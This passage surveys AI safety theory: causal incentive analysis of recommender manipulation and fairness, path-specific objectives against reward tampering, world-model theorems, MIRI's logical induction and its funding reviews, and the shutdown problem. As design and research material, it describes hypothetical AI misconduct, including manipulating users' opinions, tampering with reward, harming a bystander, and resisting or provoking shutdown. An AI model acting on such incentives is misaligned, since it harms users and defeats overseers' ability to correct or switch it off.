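### Four concepts and how to read them off a graph

All four concepts describe the relation between a variable X, the decision D and the total utility U. The notation X ⇢ Y means that one can get from X to Y by following arrows forwards.

X has **value of information** if the agent could achieve a higher expected utility by seeing X before it decides. This makes sense only for variables that D does not affect. The graphical criterion uses d-separation, Pearl's test for whether one variable can carry information about another. Information passes along a chain (X → W → Y) or a fork (X ← W → Y) unless W is among the variables already known. At a collider (X → W ← Y), it passes only if W, or something downstream of W, is known. A set of variables d-separates X from Y if it blocks every path between them. To test X, the analyst adds an arrow from X to D and checks whether

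X ⊥ U | (Pa(D) ∪ {D}) \ {X}

where Pa(D) is everything the agent observes, U here means the utility nodes downstream of D, and ⊥ means "is d-separated from". If the statement holds, X tells the agent nothing useful beyond its other observations. If it fails, X may have value of information. An agent can ignore any observation that fails to be useful in this sense, and deleting the arrows from all such observations into D produces a simpler graph called the minimal reduction.

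X has a **response incentive** if every optimal policy responds to it, meaning that forcing X to another value would change the decision in at least one situation. The criterion is a path X ⇢ D in the minimal reduction. The agent need not observe X itself, as long as X affects something the agent observes and needs.

X has **value of control** if the agent could do better by choosing both its own policy and the function that sets X. The criterion is a path X ⇢ U in the minimal reduction.

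There is an **instrumental control incentive** on X if the agent's influence on X matters to its utility. Formally, in some situation pa that the agent might observe, and for some alternative decision d, every optimal policy satisfies

E[U(X_d) | pa] ≠ E[U | pa]

The criterion for an instrumental control incentive on a variable X is a path D ⇢ X ⇢ U in the original graph, from the decision D through X to the utility U. A farmer's utility depends on rain, so rain has value of control, but the farmer has no instrumental control incentive on it because they cannot make it rain.

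Everitt and colleagues proved that each criterion is sound and complete. Soundness means that when the graph fails the test, no choice of functions and probabilities on that graph can produce the incentive. Completeness means that when the graph passes, at least one choice does produce it, so a stricter test that used only the arrows would wrongly rule out the incentive in some graphs.

The completeness proof for instrumental control is short. Take any graph with a path from D through X to a utility node. Let D be 0 or 1, let each later variable on the path copy the one before it, and set everything else to 0. The only optimal choice is D = 1, which gives a utility of 1. If X took the value it would have if D were 0, utility would be 0, so there is an instrumental control incentive on X.

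The value of information result was harder to prove, because a variable can be correlated with utility without changing the best utility an agent can reach. Nielsen and Jensen's 1999 attempt missed this distinction. Two other teams independently proved the result in 2020, which shows that researchers in causal inference were already interested in such theorems.

### A recommender and a grade predictor

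The 2021 paper's main safety example is a system that recommends posts to maximize clicks. It chooses posts using a model of the user's original opinions. The posts influence the user's opinions, and the posts and the influenced opinions together determine the clicks. The designers want posts that suit the user's interests, but they don't want the system to make the user's opinions more extreme to get more clicks. Under the criteria, the causal graph for this example allows the following incentives.

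| Variable | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original opinions | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Model of original opinions | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Influenced opinions | not applicable | no | yes | yes |
| Clicks | not applicable | not applicable | yes | yes |

The system would benefit from controlling the user's original opinions, but it cannot change them because they are in the past. It can change the influenced opinions, which lie on the path posts → influenced opinions → clicks. Everitt and colleagues suggest that a recommender might use this path to stir up strong emotions, because an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict.

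To illustrate the definition, suppose a calm user clicks on 40% of apolitical posts and 30% of political posts. Political posts make the user angry, and an angry user clicks on 80% of them. The optimal policy is to show political posts, which gets an expected 0.8 clicks per post. If the system still showed political posts but the user's opinions stayed as apolitical posts would have left them, it would get an expected 0.3. Because these values differ, there is an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions.

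The redesign rewards the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. No path now leads from the influenced opinions to the utility, so by soundness the incentive to influence those opinions is gone, whatever the numbers are. In the invented example, political posts now earn 0.3 and apolitical posts 0.4, so the system shows apolitical posts. It still has an incentive to control predicted clicks, which makes it recommend posts the user would like. The redesign fails if the prediction model was trained on data from users whose opinions earlier posts had already changed. Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest training it to predict clicks on each post as if the user saw that post alone.

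Carey's thesis changes the reward to the clicks a user would make after seeing posts that leave preferences unchanged. Nobody can observe these clicks, because the real user has seen the real posts. The thesis cites work by Carroll and colleagues on assumptions that allow them to be estimated from long records of user behaviour.

The same criteria apply to fairness. In the 2021 paper, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school an applicant attended, and the school affects the grade, but gender does not, so there is a response incentive on race but not on gender. Everitt and colleagues proved that a response incentive on a sensitive attribute exists exactly when every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair, meaning that changing the attribute would change some predictions. Hiding the high school from the predictor removes the incentive,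 but race then has value of information, so the predictor would use it if given access.

### What the graph cannot tell

To use the criteria, the analyst has to know the causal relationships. Everitt and colleagues think this is partly manageable because designers choose an agent's inputs and objective. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) designs incentives to install in personal AI agents and measures whether those incentives change the agents' behaviour. It calls the earlier analysis "descriptive" because that analysis starts from a given graph.

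The graph also doesn't show how strong an effect is, so a recommender that barely affects opinions has the same arrows as one that transforms them. Carey adds that the criteria are conclusive only when they rule an incentive out. When they allow one, nobody has established how often it occurs. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that causal diagrams can't easily express causal relationships that change over time. Carey suggests that a probability tree, which branches at each event, may describe such cases better.

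Another problem is that the same physical system can be represented by two different graphs. Carey credits the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with an example based on Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which the system learns an estimate, Q, of the reward each action will lead to. If the whole learner is the agent and reward is its utility, the next state lies on the path from action to reward, so there is an instrumental control incentive on it. If the agent is only the component that picks the action with the highest Q, its utility is Q itself, and the next state is a side effect with no such incentive. The system behaves identically in both cases, so an analyst can remove an incentive from the diagram by redrawing the agent's boundary without making the system any safer.

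A principled way to decide what counts as an agent would help. *Agency from a causal perspective*, by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, treats agency as goal-directedness, or acting as if trying to steer the world in a particular direction. *Discovering Agents*, by Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, gives a causal definition of agency that can be used to find out whether a system contains an agent. It appeared in the *Artificial Intelligence Journal* in 2023, according to the Causal Incentives Working Group's publication list. Carey thinks such methods still depend on the modeller's choice of which variables to treat as causal mechanisms and which as physical variables.

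### Removing an incentive in training

The recommender's redesign cuts one route from the decision to the utility. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) generalized this into a training method for "delicate" parts of the world, which are hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose. A person's political beliefs might be one example, since few designers would want to specify what users should believe.

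Let Z be the delicate variables and let ā be a default action. The method scores each action a by

U(a, Z_ā)

which is the utility that a would bring if Z developed as it would have under the default. The choice of a cannot affect Z inside this objective, so the objective gives the agent no instrumental control incentive on Z. Farquhar and colleagues proved this for Markov decision processes with a delicate part. To estimate Z_ā, designers can simulate a trusted policy, use a rule for how Z usually changes, or simply freeze Z at its present value.

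In their first test, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round brings a reward of 1 and the short way brings 10, but a person is blocking the short way, and the agent can push them into the river. A standard agent pushes them in and collects 10. An agent trained with the path-specific objective calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path, so it goes the long way and collects 1. If the person ends up in the river by accident, it takes the short way. When the agent acted at random 10% of the time, such accidents raised its average reward to 1.43.

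The other test used a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever they saw. All three ways of estimating Z_ā slowed the drift in users' preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Removing the incentive therefore makes a system safe only if the delicate variable is stable, meaning that ordinary behaviour is unlikely to damage it. Farquhar and colleagues consider stability hard to prove and point out that several earlier proposals relied on it without saying so.

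Some of those proposals aim to stop reward tampering. Farquhar and colleagues show that the solutions in the *Synthese* article by Everitt, Hutter and colleagues fit the same pattern, with the reward function as the delicate variable. In current-reward-function optimization, the agent evaluates future states with a frozen copy of its present reward function. With counterfactual reward functions, the agent's score comes from the reward function that would have resulted from a default policy, so it gains nothing by tampering. Decoupled approval, by Uesato and colleagues, rewards the agent for a different action from the one it took, so the action taken cannot corrupt its own feedback.

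Newer training methods use the theory too. *MONA* (2025) optimizes each step for its immediate results and for an overseer's approval, which can reflect longer-term effects. Its main theorem applies the path criterion from the 2021 paper. At each step, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent has a control incentive on all later states and rewards, while a MONA agent has one only on that step's outcome and two rewards. Other theorists have adopted the notation. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses causal influence diagrams to formalize how to get an AI system to report what it knows.

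### Side effects and several decisions

A recommender can change people's opinions even when the change doesn't increase clicks. For example, the videos that users already prefer to click on might also be persuasive. The recommender then has no instrumental control incentive on opinions, but the harm may be the same as if it did.

*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*, an extended version of the 2021 paper that forms a chapter of Carey's 2024 thesis, covers this case. There is an impact incentive on X if every optimal policy moves X further than some threshold from its value under a baseline policy. The sound and complete criterion is that the decision affects both X and some utility node (D ⇢ X and D ⇢ U). The path to utility need not pass through X.

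A path-specific objective does not remove side effects. An impact measure can limit them by penalizing the agent for moving X away from the baseline, but the penalty makes X part of the agent's objective, which gives the agent an instrumental control incentive to hold X in place. The thesis recommends choosing between the two according to what the designer fears. If the designer fears that the recommender will manipulate people, a path-specific objective prevents the incentive to do so and leaves users free to discover new interests. An impact measure is for designers who fear that people will become extremists for any reason, including the work of politically motivated content creators, and it would have the recommender suppress that content.

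The thesis also extends the criteria to agents that make several decisions. The analyst picks one decision, treats the others as chance events and applies the single-decision test. If the test rules out an incentive, the agent does not have it at that decision, whichever policy it follows elsewhere. If the test allows an incentive, whether the agent has it may depend on how it makes the other decisions. For example, the second digit of a two-digit combination lock matters only if the first is right.

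### Agents that must contain a model of the world

Most AI systems do not come with a causal graph, which may be why, as Carey notes, only a few researchers have used the incentive concepts in practical experiments. Two theorems suggest that sufficiently capable agents must have learned much of the information needed for such a graph themselves. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Jonathan Richens and Everitt proved that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. The paper appeared in 2024 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, where it received an honourable mention for the outstanding paper award.

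Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related theorem at ICML about agents that pursue many goals in one environment. The environment has finitely many states, all of which the agent can reach from one another. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another. The agent has a failure rate δ if, on every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Let P be the true probability that an action in one state leads to another. The agent's policy alone then determines an estimate P̂ of it, with

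|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition with a probability of 0.5 and an agent with a failure rate of 10% on goals of up to 101 subgoals, the error is at most about 0.075. The bound shrinks as the maximum number of subgoals grows, so an agent that can pursue long goals must have an accurate model even if it often fails.

The proof is a procedure for extracting the model from the agent's behaviour, without access to its internal workings. It gives the agent goals that it can meet in either of two incompatible ways. The agent's choice indicates which way is more likely to succeed, and enough of these choices give an estimate of the probabilities. Richens and colleagues also proved that the procedure cannot work for agents that care only about the next step, because such agents can act optimally without a model.

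They tested the procedure on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption, but the average error in the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The theorem shows that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. It assumes that the agent sees the full state and never acts at random. Cifuentes (2026) removed both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* and showed that less general agents must contain a model too.

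An agent that can pursue many goals may still know less about causes than one that can adapt to new environments. If X and Y change at the same moment, the transition probabilities usually do not determine which causes the other. An agent could pursue every goal optimally without knowing which, but it might fail if someone intervened on X.

If designers could extract such models, they might obtain the graph that incentive analysis requires. Before the ICML paper, Carey doubted this because real systems are not fully general and their knowledge may be spread across millions of weights. The extraction procedure does not require inspecting the weights, but Richens and colleagues have demonstrated it only in small simulated environments. Carey also objected that measuring the strength of an incentive requires comparing what the same user would do in two different histories. That objection still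 stands, because the 2024 theorem guarantees only that an agent can predict the effects of interventions.

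## MIRI's agent theory and how outside reviewers judged it

Assistance games and causal influence diagrams treat the agent as separate from its environment. The agent receives observations, computes the best policy with no limit on time, and acts. A real AI system is a program running on a physical computer inside the world it reasons about. It cannot work out everything that follows from what it knows, and it may have to predict other programs that are trying to predict it. MIRI's theorists thought nobody could yet explain how such a system should reason, even with an enormous computer, so they studied that question.

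### The 2014 agenda and deconfusion

MIRI published its first research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, in 2014. In a 2018 update, MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that embedded agency had been one of its main priorities since 2014. Embedded agency is the study of reasoners that are smaller than their environment, have no sharp boundary with it, must reason about themselves, and may have parts that work against each other.

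Soares wanted answers to these questions for the sake of what he called deconfusion, which means getting to the point where people can think about a subject "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". He did not expect the answers to tell engineers how to build a safe AI. His example of deconfusion is infinity. At ten he was confused about how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, as were the best mathematicians of 1700. By twenty he could think about it clearly, because later mathematicians had worked out coherent concepts that anyone could learn.

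Soares saw similar confusion in AI safety. The Go program AlphaGo reasons only about a Go board, so nobody worries that it will take over the world. A dangerous system would have to reason about the real world, but it is hard to say exactly what that means. Hunter-gatherers who believed that spirits filled the forest had a model of reality, even though it was wrong, while a chess program has no such model.

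Outsiders find it hard to check whether this kind of work is making progress. Soares admitted that the evidence was mostly abstract argument, with little support from demonstrations, and guessed that most people outside MIRI would see no practical interest in the work. In a 2016 email, which Soares (2016) printed in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that he expected a usable safety technique to have a core simple enough to explain in three paragraphs. He thought it would seem obvious to any reviewer who had not struggled with the problem for years, and he took hard-looking proofs as a sign that MIRI was still "flailing around". If he was right, difficulty is a poor guide to the value of such work, and reviewers need another way to tell a deep simple idea from a shallow one.

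Much of MIRI's mathematics is about formal logic, although Soares did not expect advanced AI to reason by proving theorems. He used logic because it already has ways to write statements such as "this program outputs 7". MIRI's method was to imagine designing a safe AI with a computer the size of Jupiter, and to look for steps that nobody knew how to carry out even with that much computing power.

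### Logical induction

MIRI's best-known result concerns logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that can be computed without new evidence, such as the 87,653rd digit of π. Before anyone computes the digit, it seems sensible to give a probability of 10% to its being a 7. But this violates standard probability theory, in which B must be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. If the digit is in fact a 7, then in the logician's sense every statement implies that it is, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfect Bayesian reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

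Conjectures raise the same difficulty. In 2016 mathematicians had plenty of evidence for the Riemann hypothesis but no proof, and Garrabrant and colleagues used belief in it as an example of something probability theory cannot account for.

"Logical Induction" treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices. Each sentence φ of a formal language has a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. On day n the reasoner will buy or sell that share at the price ℙₙ(φ), so a probability of 50% means a price of 50 cents. Meanwhile a slow theorem prover, called the deductive process, produces a growing list of proved sentences, D₁ ⊆ D₂ ⊆ D₃ ⊆ …. A trader is a rule that sets a trade Tₙ for each day n, and each trade depends continuously on the prices. The trader is efficiently computable if a program can write down the rule for day n in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of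 n.

After n days the trader's holdings are worth

𝕎(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ)

where 𝕎 is a way of making every sentence true or false that is consistent with Dₙ. Many such assignments are possible on any given day, so the holdings have many possible values. A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, have no upper limit but never fall below some fixed loss. The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. A reasoner whose prices meet it is a logical inductor.

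The criterion weakens an old argument for probability theory, which holds that a rational person's betting odds should never allow a "Dutch book", a set of bets that makes a bookie money however things turn out. A bookie who knows one logical fact that the person doesn't can always set one up, so only someone who knows all of logic could pass the test. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore required safety only from bookies with limited computing time.

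Many proofs about logical inductors describe a trader who would get rich if the theorem were false. Suppose the price of some sentence kept moving between 40 and 60 cents forever. A trader could buy one share at 40, sell it at 60 and repeat, without ever owning more than one share. The trader's possible losses would stay small while the profits grew without limit. A logical inductor is defined to rule out such a trader, so its prices must settle down.

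A similar argument shows that a logical inductor learns patterns before it can prove them. Suppose an efficient program produces one theorem a day, and the theorem prover proves each one only much later. If the price of each new theorem stayed around 90 cents, a trader could keep buying and profit when the theorems were proved. The inductor must therefore learn to price each theorem near $1 on the day it appears. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas to start trusting the rest.

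Logical inductors can also handle sentences about themselves. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its own price on day n is below 50 cents. If the price is clearly lower, the sentence is true and a share is worth more than its price. If the price is higher, the sentence is false and the share is worthless. When the inductor meets a new sentence of this kind each day, the prices it assigns converge to 50 cents, and no trader can reliably predict whether a price will be above or below 50 cents.

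Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program can meet the criterion, and their algorithm does it with two subroutines. One, TradingFirm, combines the traders on a list of every efficiently computable trader. On day n it includes the first n traders, each with many budgets. It gives trader k with a budget of b dollars the weight 2^(−k−b), which keeps the total risk finite. If any trader on the list can exploit the market, so can TradingFirm.

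The other subroutine, MarketMaker, checks what the firm would do at different prices until it finds prices at which the firm can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, whichever sentences turn out to be true. Such prices always exist because the firm's trades change continuously with the prices. With a single sentence, for example, if the firm buys at a low price and sells at a high one, it does neither at some price in between. If it still wants to buy at $1, MarketMaker can charge $1, since no share ever pays more. Over all the days, the firm gains at most ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = $1, so neither the firm nor any trader in it can exploit the market.

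The algorithm is computable but far too slow to use, because MarketMaker finds its prices by going through every possible price list until one works. Also, no program can compute, for every theorem and every threshold below $1, a day after which a logical inductor's price for the theorem stays above that threshold. Such a program would let anyone find out whether a given sentence has a proof by searching for one while watching the price. The price of an unprovable sentence settles below $1, so it would eventually be below some threshold after the day computed for that threshold, which never happens to a theorem. But no program can decide provability for every sentence.

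The guarantees therefore apply only in the long run. A logical inductor would still meet the criterion if someone replaced its first million days of prices with random numbers. Garrabrant and colleagues called their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They collected 17 properties that philosophers and logicians wanted from such a reasoner, and showed that their algorithm has 12 of them. They designed it for only two of the 12, computability and resistance to exploitation, and the other ten follow. The missing properties include efficiency and the ability to decide which questions are worth thinking about.

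The full paper is more than 120 pages long. A shorter version without the proofs appeared in the proceedings of TARK, a conference on theories of rationality and knowledge that draws logicians, economists and computer scientists.

### Reflective oracles and functional decision theory

Agents that try to predict each other face a separate problem. In matching pennies, one player wins if both choose the same side of a coin, and the other wins if they choose differently. If both players are programs that simulate each other, neither simulation ever ends. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, avoided this loop with an imaginary device, the oracle, that answers questions of the form "Does program M return 1 with a probability greater than p?", where M may consult the same oracle. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. This handles a program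 that asks whether it will return 1 with a probability greater than one half and then does the opposite. Any fixed answer would be wrong, but if the oracle says yes half the time, the program returns 1 half the time, and both answers are allowed. The paper proved that such an oracle exists, and that agents who use it to maximize expected utility play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Game theory can then treat players as part of the world instead of as special objects outside it. Reflective oracles are uncomputable, but Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, notes that some are "limit computable", so a program can make guesses that eventually settle on the right answers. A follow-up paper on the oracles appeared at UAI in 2016, and theorists still use them to model players who reason about each other's strategies, for example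 in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025).

Soares and Fallenstein looked for one simple rule that would do better than causal decision theory in Newcomb's problem and better than evidential decision theory in medical cases where an act is associated with a disease but doesn't cause it. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to also take an open box containing $1,000. Causal decision theory counts only what an act brings about, so someone who follows it takes both boxes and usually gets $1,000. Evidential decision theory counts what an act is evidence for, so someone who follows it takes only the closed box and usually gets the million, but also gives up harmless pleasures that merely tend to go with a disease.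 Under functional decision theory, agents choose as if they were setting the output of the mathematical function that their decision process computes. The predictor's forecast depends on that function and the disease does not, so they take one box and enjoy the pleasure. Two copies of such an agent also cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. To reach that choice, each copy has to consider what would happen if its function returned "defect", although the function in fact returns "cooperate" and could not logically do otherwise. Soares thought that this required a theory of logical uncertainty. Garrabrant and colleagues could not say whether logical inductors have sensible beliefs about impossible cases like this one.

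### The 2016 review

In 2016 Open Philanthropy tried to judge the quality of this research before deciding how much money to give MIRI. It recruited four technical advisors (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) and eight outside reviewers (seven computer science professors and one graduate student). MIRI submitted five results, four of them written up as papers, and two advisors read each paper. Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's program officer for AI risk, also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda and how it would make AI safer.

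MIRI considered the fifth result, logical induction, its most impressive work, but asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. The outside reviewers therefore never saw it, and only Dewey and Christiano assessed it, after hearing a presentation.

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress on its agenda. It also judged, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other research it might fund. Reviewers generally found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The advisors compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor, and thought a supervised student would have done much more. The exception was the theorem-proving paper by Fallenstein and Kumar, which an outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have done. Kosoy's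 draft received very mixed reviews.

The advisors strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years, which now looks like the scenario that matters. Christiano, who had thought about these problems longest, was the most optimistic of the four.

Soares quoted and answered the individual reviews. One outside reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* called the researchers smart but thought they had "no real computer science sensibilities". A reviewer of *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* found gaps in the main proof and suggested using an existing framework for delayed feedback. Another thought the paper added very little to existing knowledge.

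An advisor raised an objection that also applies to logical induction. A system that will eventually reason perfectly can still be dangerous today, because it can be certain of something it hasn't proved, as long as more computation would correct it. The advisor also argued that a system could miss some patterns and still be perfectly safe if it estimated its uncertainty accurately. The advisor preferred work like double Q-learning, which corrects reinforcement learning systems' known tendency to overestimate how good their situation is. Soares agreed that this work was valuable, but thought machine learning researchers would do it without MIRI.

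Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 after considering $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have been enough for four to six more researchers. It was unsure of its own judgement, wanted a variety of approaches to AI safety, and credited MIRI with describing the problem of aligning AI with human values before almost anyone else. Part of the money was also a thank-you for the time MIRI's senior staff had spent on the review.

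### MIRI's forecasts and Lewis's reply

Before the reviews came in, Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, asked Soares to predict them. Soares gave these probabilities for the outside reviewers' ratings.

| Paper | Bad | Middling | Good | What reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Not very impressed |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 35% | 57% | 8% | Little new, gaps in a proof |
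| Kosoy's draft | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed |
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 25% | 65% | 10% | Technically impressive |

He was right about the two papers on logical uncertainty. He was most wrong about the theorem-proving paper, the only one of the four that a conference had already accepted. He had also said he would be surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws. After the review of *Asymptotic Convergence*, he conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and his colleague Jessica Taylor posted clarifications.

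Soares expected *Inductive Coherence* to get comments like those MIRI had already received from IJCAI reviewers. He thought most reviewers would find the paper well written and correct, but would doubt that the mathematics was hard and would not quite understand the problem. So MIRI had evidently sent at least some of its theory to a mainstream conference by 2016.

Soares accepted that neither paper on logical uncertainty was compelling by itself. *Inductive Coherence* showed how to respect logical relations between claims, so that the probabilities of two mutually exclusive claims never add up to more than 1. *Asymptotic Convergence* showed how to learn from frequencies, so that someone who has seen many digits of π gives a late digit the same chance of being a 5 as a 3. The simplest method for each turned out to be incompatible with the other. MIRI claimed that the insight lay in identifying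 these two abilities and noticing the conflict, which led to logical induction. The proofs were easy, and Soares said that one had taken less than a week.

Gregory Lewis, who had complained about MIRI's lack of tangible results more than four years earlier, was not convinced. In an online exchange with Soares, he agreed that the graduate-student comparison was harsh, because the papers were a selection. But he found it hard to imagine a fairer hearing, since Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI. If even Dewey could not see the value of the research after 100 hours, Lewis thought the most likely explanation was that it was not very good. He said that blaming a lack of understanding made MIRI look "more like a mystical tradition than a research group". He also asked why MIRI had not sent its best papers by academic standards.

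Soares blamed a misunderstanding. Open Philanthropy had asked for MIRI's most important results, and he had not expected it to give so much weight to how technically impressive each paper was. MIRI had also offered the UAI paper on reflective oracles, which he gave at least a 40% chance of a good rating, but Open Philanthropy left it out because it did not meet other criteria. This may have been partly because Christiano had helped invent reflective oracles, and Open Philanthropy wanted to avoid having advisors judge work connected to their own. Soares also admitted that he had answered Dewey's questions poorly until late in the process.

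The omissions weaken Lewis's argument about the quality of MIRI's research, since the outside reviewers saw neither logical induction nor the UAI paper. Lewis's argument about communication was stronger. Conference reviewers spend far less time on a paper than Dewey spent on MIRI's agenda, and they cannot ask its authors for weeks of explanation.

### The 2017 grant

The following year Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, about half of MIRI's expected budget. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher who was regarded in the field as outstanding and was interested in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had never before found someone of that standing who was as excited about MIRI's research. It had also made more AI safety grants by then, so it was less worried that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement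 of MIRI's approach.

The grant, at $1.25 million a year, was still smaller than the one Open Philanthropy had decided against in 2016. Open Philanthropy's advisors on balance remained sceptical, but it now had better grounds to think that MIRI's research had a real chance of being extremely valuable, because it was so unlike other safety work. Lewis had bet Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds that the next review would be no more favourable; he lost, and Shulman had the money sent to MIRI.

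### Mathematics, science or neither

In 2025, researchers in agent foundations were still arguing about what kind of evidence their field should produce. Altair (2025) argued in *Agent foundations* that the field is neither mathematics nor science in the usual sense. Mathematicians can study axioms that describe nothing real, and scientists test their theories against observations. Altair wants to understand something real, agents, but works almost entirely by trying to define concepts and prove theorems. Researchers in the field do not yet know which mathematical objects are the right ones.

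Altair models his approach on the theory of computation. Alan Turing wanted to understand computation itself, and Altair doubts that experiments helped with the 1936 paper that founded the subject. He thinks anyone with enough experience of computing could have worked out much of the theory by thinking, and that people already have enough experience of agents to develop a theory of agents the same way. He sees no use in experimenting on current AI models because they do not show what he is trying to understand, and powerful agents do not exist yet and would be too dangerous to build for a test.

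The most popular reply, from an anonymous commenter, was that only experiments can show whether a mathematical framework describes anything. The commenter argued that humans are agents, and that current AI models are partly agents that anyone can easily test. If a theory of agency has no implications for either, there is little reason to trust it about the first powerful AI. The commenter also thought that computation might be a rare case of an intuitive idea with a neat formal definition, and that people remember Turing's success and forget the many elegant theories that produced nothing useful.

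Another commenter, aysja, answered that thought experiments and mathematics had produced many of science's basic concepts, including Einstein's account of simultaneity and the Turing machine. Most experiments also produce nothing useful, so a high failure rate is not an argument against theory in particular. The anonymous commenter replied that scientists kept such ideas only after checking them against observations. That is true of relativity but less clearly true of the Turing machine, which became the standard definition of computation without a decisive experiment.

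Someone else compared agent foundations to string theory, which physicists have criticized for avoiding tests. Altair replied that he does want a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems. This is hard to reconcile with his view that experiments on today's models would be useless, although that view allows for tests once the theory exists. AI agents have become much more capable since he wrote, so there is now more to test such a theory on. *Agent foundations paradigmatizing in math and science* (November 2025) reviewed the discussion and concluded that researchers had not settled what kind of subject agent foundations is.

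## One problem in three formalisms: letting humans switch an AI off

MIRI, the Berkeley group and the causal researchers mostly worked on different questions, so they may have published in different places simply because their subjects differed. But all three groups asked how to design a capable agent that lets people turn it off, and all three answered with definitions and theorems. MIRI's paper appeared at a workshop in January 2015, while the other two groups published theirs at main conferences.

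The question predates all three formalisms. In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing wondered whether people could keep intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it will probably not reach the goal if it is off. His argument contradicts commentators who see no difficulty because they think a machine would resist only if someone had programmed it to value its own survival.

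### MIRI's shutdown button

Stuart Armstrong, later of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed removing that reason in *Utility indifference* (2010). He imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. The threat is weak against a very intelligent AI, which need only take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. He suggested making the AI indifferent to the detonation, so that it would have no motive to interfere.

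Five years later Armstrong and three MIRI researchers turned this into a formal problem in *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015). They called an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists outside correction. Such an agent lets its programmers alter it or turn it off, and does not manipulate or deceive them. It repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports them, and any new agent it builds is also corrigible.

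Soares and colleagues rejected two easy solutions at the start. One is to penalize the agent for deceiving its programmers or blocking the button. The agent would then look for unpenalized ways to influence the programmers, and Soares and colleagues thought it a mistake to build a system that runs such a search at all. They compared the penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread.

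The other easy solution is to make the agent uncertain about its own utility function, an idea the Berkeley researchers built on two years later. Soares and colleagues imagined an agent that maximizes the internal satisfaction of all humans and has to find out what satisfies them. Its programmers expect that if it does something alarming, they can stop it by telling it they are dissatisfied. But the agent would study whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and would resist being stopped from drugging them. It is uncertain only about what produces satisfaction, so its uncertainty doesn't correct the programmers' mistake of making satisfaction the goal.

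Their model has three steps. The agent takes an action a₁, the programmers either press the shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent observes their choice and takes a second action a₂. There are two utility functions. U_N is the programmers' first attempt to write down what they want, which may be wrong, and U_S rewards shutting down. The task is to combine them into one function U that meets five requirements. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button. It should have no incentive to prevent the press and no incentive to cause it. It should build other machines only if they obey the button too. Otherwise it should maximize U_N.

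The obvious combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. Suppose normal work is worth 10 and there is an even chance of a press. If shutdown is worth 0, the agent expects 5, so it would give up 1 to disable the button and be sure of the remaining 9. If shutdown is worth 20, the agent expects 15, but it can get 20 by pressing the button itself. An agent that cannot reach the button might do something harmful to make the programmers press it. Soares and colleagues proved that setting the value of shutdown too low or too high always creates one of these incentives. Matching the two values in advance is not enough, since an agent that later won the lottery would have more to lose from shutdown.

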